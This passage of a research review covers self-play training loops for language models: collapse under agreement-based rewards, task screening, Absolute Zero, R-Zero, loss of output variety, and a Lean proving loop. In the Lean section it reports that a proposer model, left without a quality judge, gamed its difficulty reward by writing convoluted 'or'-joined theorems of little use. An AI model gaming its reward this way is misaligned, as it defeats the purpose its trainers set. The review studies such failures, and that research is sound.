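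The model didn't collapse within 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved scores on other tests even when nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model can't have learned much from those answers, so the early gains must have another source. He et al. cite research that attributes some of these gains to learning the expected output format.

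The starting model also mattered. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers. A better model can therefore gain more from such a loop, which fits the view that combining models multiplies the benefits of scale.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, shows a similar pattern in another method. Two maths models trained on selections of their own answers. By the third round, the model with 1.5 billion weights had gained 3.2 points, reaching 40.3%, and the one with 7 billion had gained 5.3 points, reaching 50.6%. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores.

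### Rewarding agreement and screening tasks

In self-play, the models also write the tasks, so both bad tasks and bad answers can damage training. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the two problems. They used one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both the proposer, which wrote a short Python program and an input, and the solver, which predicted what the program would print.

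One of the solver's rewards was for agreement among its 16 attempts. The reward for each attempt was the fraction of the 16 that gave the same answer. Suppose nine attempts share a wrong answer, four are right, and the other three all differ. The reward is 9/16, or 0.56, for each of the nine, 4/16, or 0.25, for each right attempt, and 1/16, or 0.06, for each of the other three. GRPO then gives the shared wrong answer an advantage of +0.84 and the right answer −0.69, so training makes the right answer less likely. If the reward were instead for matching the program's true output, the right attempts would have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

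The researchers also ran the tests with and without a filter, which ran each proposed program twice and accepted it only if it worked and printed the same thing both times. They repeated the tests in a small artificial language in which every valid program prints exactly one whole number.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Screen | Python accuracy | Artificial language accuracy |
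|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| true output | true output | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| true output | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| its own claimed output | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| true output | true output | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| its own claimed output | true output | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| true output | agreement | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| its own claimed output | agreement | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

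With the screen on, rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding the true output. With it off, every Python run collapsed. Solvers rewarded for agreement agreed on almost everything within about 200 steps, and were almost always wrong. Solvers rewarded for true outputs failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output could change from run to run, for example with Python's random ordering of some data, so no prediction could be reliably right. The artificial language has no such programs, and solvers rewarded for true outputs there stayed near their starting accuracy.

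Small failures in the screen were hard to notice. When it admitted 5% of the bad programs, test accuracy barely changed, even though the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when the screen admitted 20% of the bad programs, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict screen is enough to keep self-play stable, whatever the reward, but that seems too strong. An experiment by He and colleagues used existing maths problems, which were presumably mostly sound, and training on agreement still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, whereas Pu and colleagues' runs lasted at most 700. The gains in the artificial language were also small for a test of 150 problems, and some of the rise from 0.14 in Python may come from learning the answer format.

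Newer systems include similar filters. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which uses self-play for long tasks, removes tasks if software can't verify that they were completed, and it gives the proposer no reward for them.

### Why screened loops stop learning

The Python runs plateaued even with the screen on. In the run with true outputs for both roles, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored problems, and stopped improving after about step 440.

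Late in screened training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool. A useful task must be valid and neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. The solver had mastered most of what the proposer could write, and because both were the same model, the proposer had no separate knowledge to use. Loosening the screen didn't help, because it let in bad programs instead of good new ones. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

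Choosing tasks by difficulty alone also has limits. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposer for tasks that would change the solver's weights in the same direction as a small set of reference tasks. This raised accuracy by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in maths compared with rewarding difficulty. But the reference tasks come from outside the loop, so some of the gain may come from the information they provide about what to train for.

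### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Two systems from 2025 show the difference between a loop with an outside check and one without. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes and solves programming puzzles, starting from a single trivial program that returns its input. To solve a puzzle, the model predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits some examples. Python provides the outside check on both the puzzles and the answers.

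The proposer gets no reward if the solver always or never succeeds. Otherwise its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a puzzle solved in one attempt out of four gives a reward of 0.75. Training on these puzzles raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on human-written coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the score of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

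R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues, has no outside check. One model writes maths questions, another answers each of them several times, and the most common answer becomes the answer key. The questioner's reward is highest when half of the attempts agree with that answer. It therefore learns to write questions that are difficult for the solver, but the most common answer to those is also more likely to be wrong. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, Python provides the answers, which are as reliable for hard puzzles as for easy ones.

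Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-weight model and tested it on 500 maths problems:

| Round | Right on one attempt | Right on at least one of eight | Different correct solution paths per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

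Accuracy peaked in round 4. By round 15 the model's outputs had become much less varied, and it could no longer solve many problems that it had previously solved in at least one of eight attempts.

This resembles model collapse, the loss of rare material when models train repeatedly on text that models wrote. Suppose a solution method appears in one of every 1,000 texts a model writes. If the next model learns only from 1,000 of those texts, there is a 37% chance that none contains the method. In that case, later models can't learn it from their predecessors. Including human-written data in the training reduces this risk. A self-play loop that keeps only the majority answers can lose rare methods even faster.

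Wang and colleagues measure how much new material each round adds. They train a very small language model on the text from one round, then compare how well it predicts that text and the next round's text. The difference, which they call learnable information gain, reached zero in round 3 of the R-Zero run, just before accuracy peaked. They saw the same rise, plateau and decline in six methods, and the warning from this measure came one to four rounds before each peak. Stopping at the warning raised the average final score from 39.0% to 46.3%.

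The measure detects unfamiliar text, which may not be useful, since random characters would also be hard to predict. But the model could still learn after the loop had run out of useful material. When the researchers added outside examples resembling the problems that the model got wrong, the loop could improve again, and their best version raised the average maths score by another 2.1 points.

In one comparison, Absolute Zero did slightly worse in maths than R-Zero, averaging 46.5% against 48.9%. R-Zero practises on maths questions and Absolute Zero on programs, so the result shows that practising on the right kind of problem can matter more over a few rounds than having a reliable check. Absolute Zero's outside check may still have helped.

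### When an outside check is not enough

Training can fail even when every reward is correct. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-weight model on programming problems, using software to grade each program. The model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps and fell almost to zero by step 200. That was one run, but shorter runs with different random seeds and a smaller model showed the same rise and fall. Lin's explanation is that training narrowed the model to a few patterns that earned rewards and damaged its general ability to write code.

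GRPO gave better final results than the simpler algorithm Lin used at first, but accuracy still fell about 17 points from its peak by the end of a typical 20-step run. Stopping near the peak also helped.

Models also lost variety in *SQL-Zero* (2026), where they invent and solve database questions. The first round of training produced a gain, but repeating the loop didn't add to it. Each new model inherited its predecessor's weights, and entropy, a measure of how varied a model's choices are, fell from 0.34 to about 0.06 by the third round.

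The longest successful loop combined an outside check with several protections against these failures. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model to write proofs in Lean for 200 rounds, using a fixed set of 3,323 problems. In each round, a copy of the model called the Conjecturer wrote an easier, related problem for every problem still unsolved. The Solver tried each original and new problem eight times, and Lean checked the proofs. Another copy, the Guide, scored the new problems for relevance and clarity.

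The Conjecturer's reward was the Guide's score multiplied by a score for difficulty. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to write long, convoluted theorems, more than 80% of which ended in several alternatives joined by "or". The Solver could prove many of these, but they helped less with the original problems. Self-play without the unsolved problems to work from did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the Solver with an algorithm that made its outputs less varied also removed the benefit, because the Solver solved nearly every problem either every time or never, which left the Conjecturer without a useful reward.

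The full method appears to have taught the model something new. Self-play eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Still, the curve that Bailey and colleagues fitted to the results levels off at about 67% of all the problems, so even this loop may not keep improving indefinitely.

It also had outside help. The researchers read generated problems and adjusted the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they saw. The Guide learned its output format from 2,048 examples that GPT-4.1 mini wrote, and GPT-5 mini removed impossible problems from the original set.

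### Comparisons with larger models

Some trained models matched larger ones, but usually the larger model hadn't received the same training.

| Loop | Outside check | Length of run | Comparison with a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramaniam and colleagues | none | 5 rounds | no clear comparison |
| Srivastava and colleagues | none | 2 rounds | trained 7B beat untrained 14B on GSM-Plus, but not on GSM8K |
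| He and colleagues | none in the voting runs | about 1,000 steps | none |
| R-Zero, run by Wang and colleagues | none | 15 rounds | trained 4B nearly matched untrained 8B |
| Pu and colleagues | Python screens tasks and, in some runs, grades answers | up to 700 steps | none |
| Absolute Zero | Python checks tasks and answers | more than 200 steps | trained 7B beat untrained 14B |
| Lin | software grades programs | 200 steps | none |
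| Bailey and colleagues | Lean checks proofs | 200 rounds | trained 7B beat 671B on its training problems |

The Absolute Zero comparison provides little evidence about whether training can substitute for size. The untrained 14B model scored 40.1 and the untrained 7B model scored 40.2, so the larger model had no advantage for training to replace. After the same training, the 14B model scored 53.3, three points above the trained 7B model. The gains grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3B to 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B. The 3B model also stopped improving on the kind of task it trained on, while the larger models continued to improve.

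R-Zero gives a better estimate of how much size a loop can replace. On seven maths tests, it raised the average of a 4B model from 42.6% to 48.9%, while an 8B model without the loop scored 49.3%. The loop made up for roughly one doubling in size. But it also raised the 8B model to 54.7%, which restored most of the gap between them.

Bailey and colleagues' 7B model overcame a much bigger difference in size, proving more of the 3,323 problems than a 671B model from the same DeepSeek family. However, the large model had four attempts at each problem and no further training. The small one had about 1,600 attempts at each over the 200 rounds, trained on its successes, and was credited with every problem it solved at least once. Its score measures progress on problems it practised on, so the result doesn't show that it would beat the large model on new theorems. Bailey and colleagues didn't run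 the loop with the larger model, but they expect bigger models to benefit more because they should write better practice problems.
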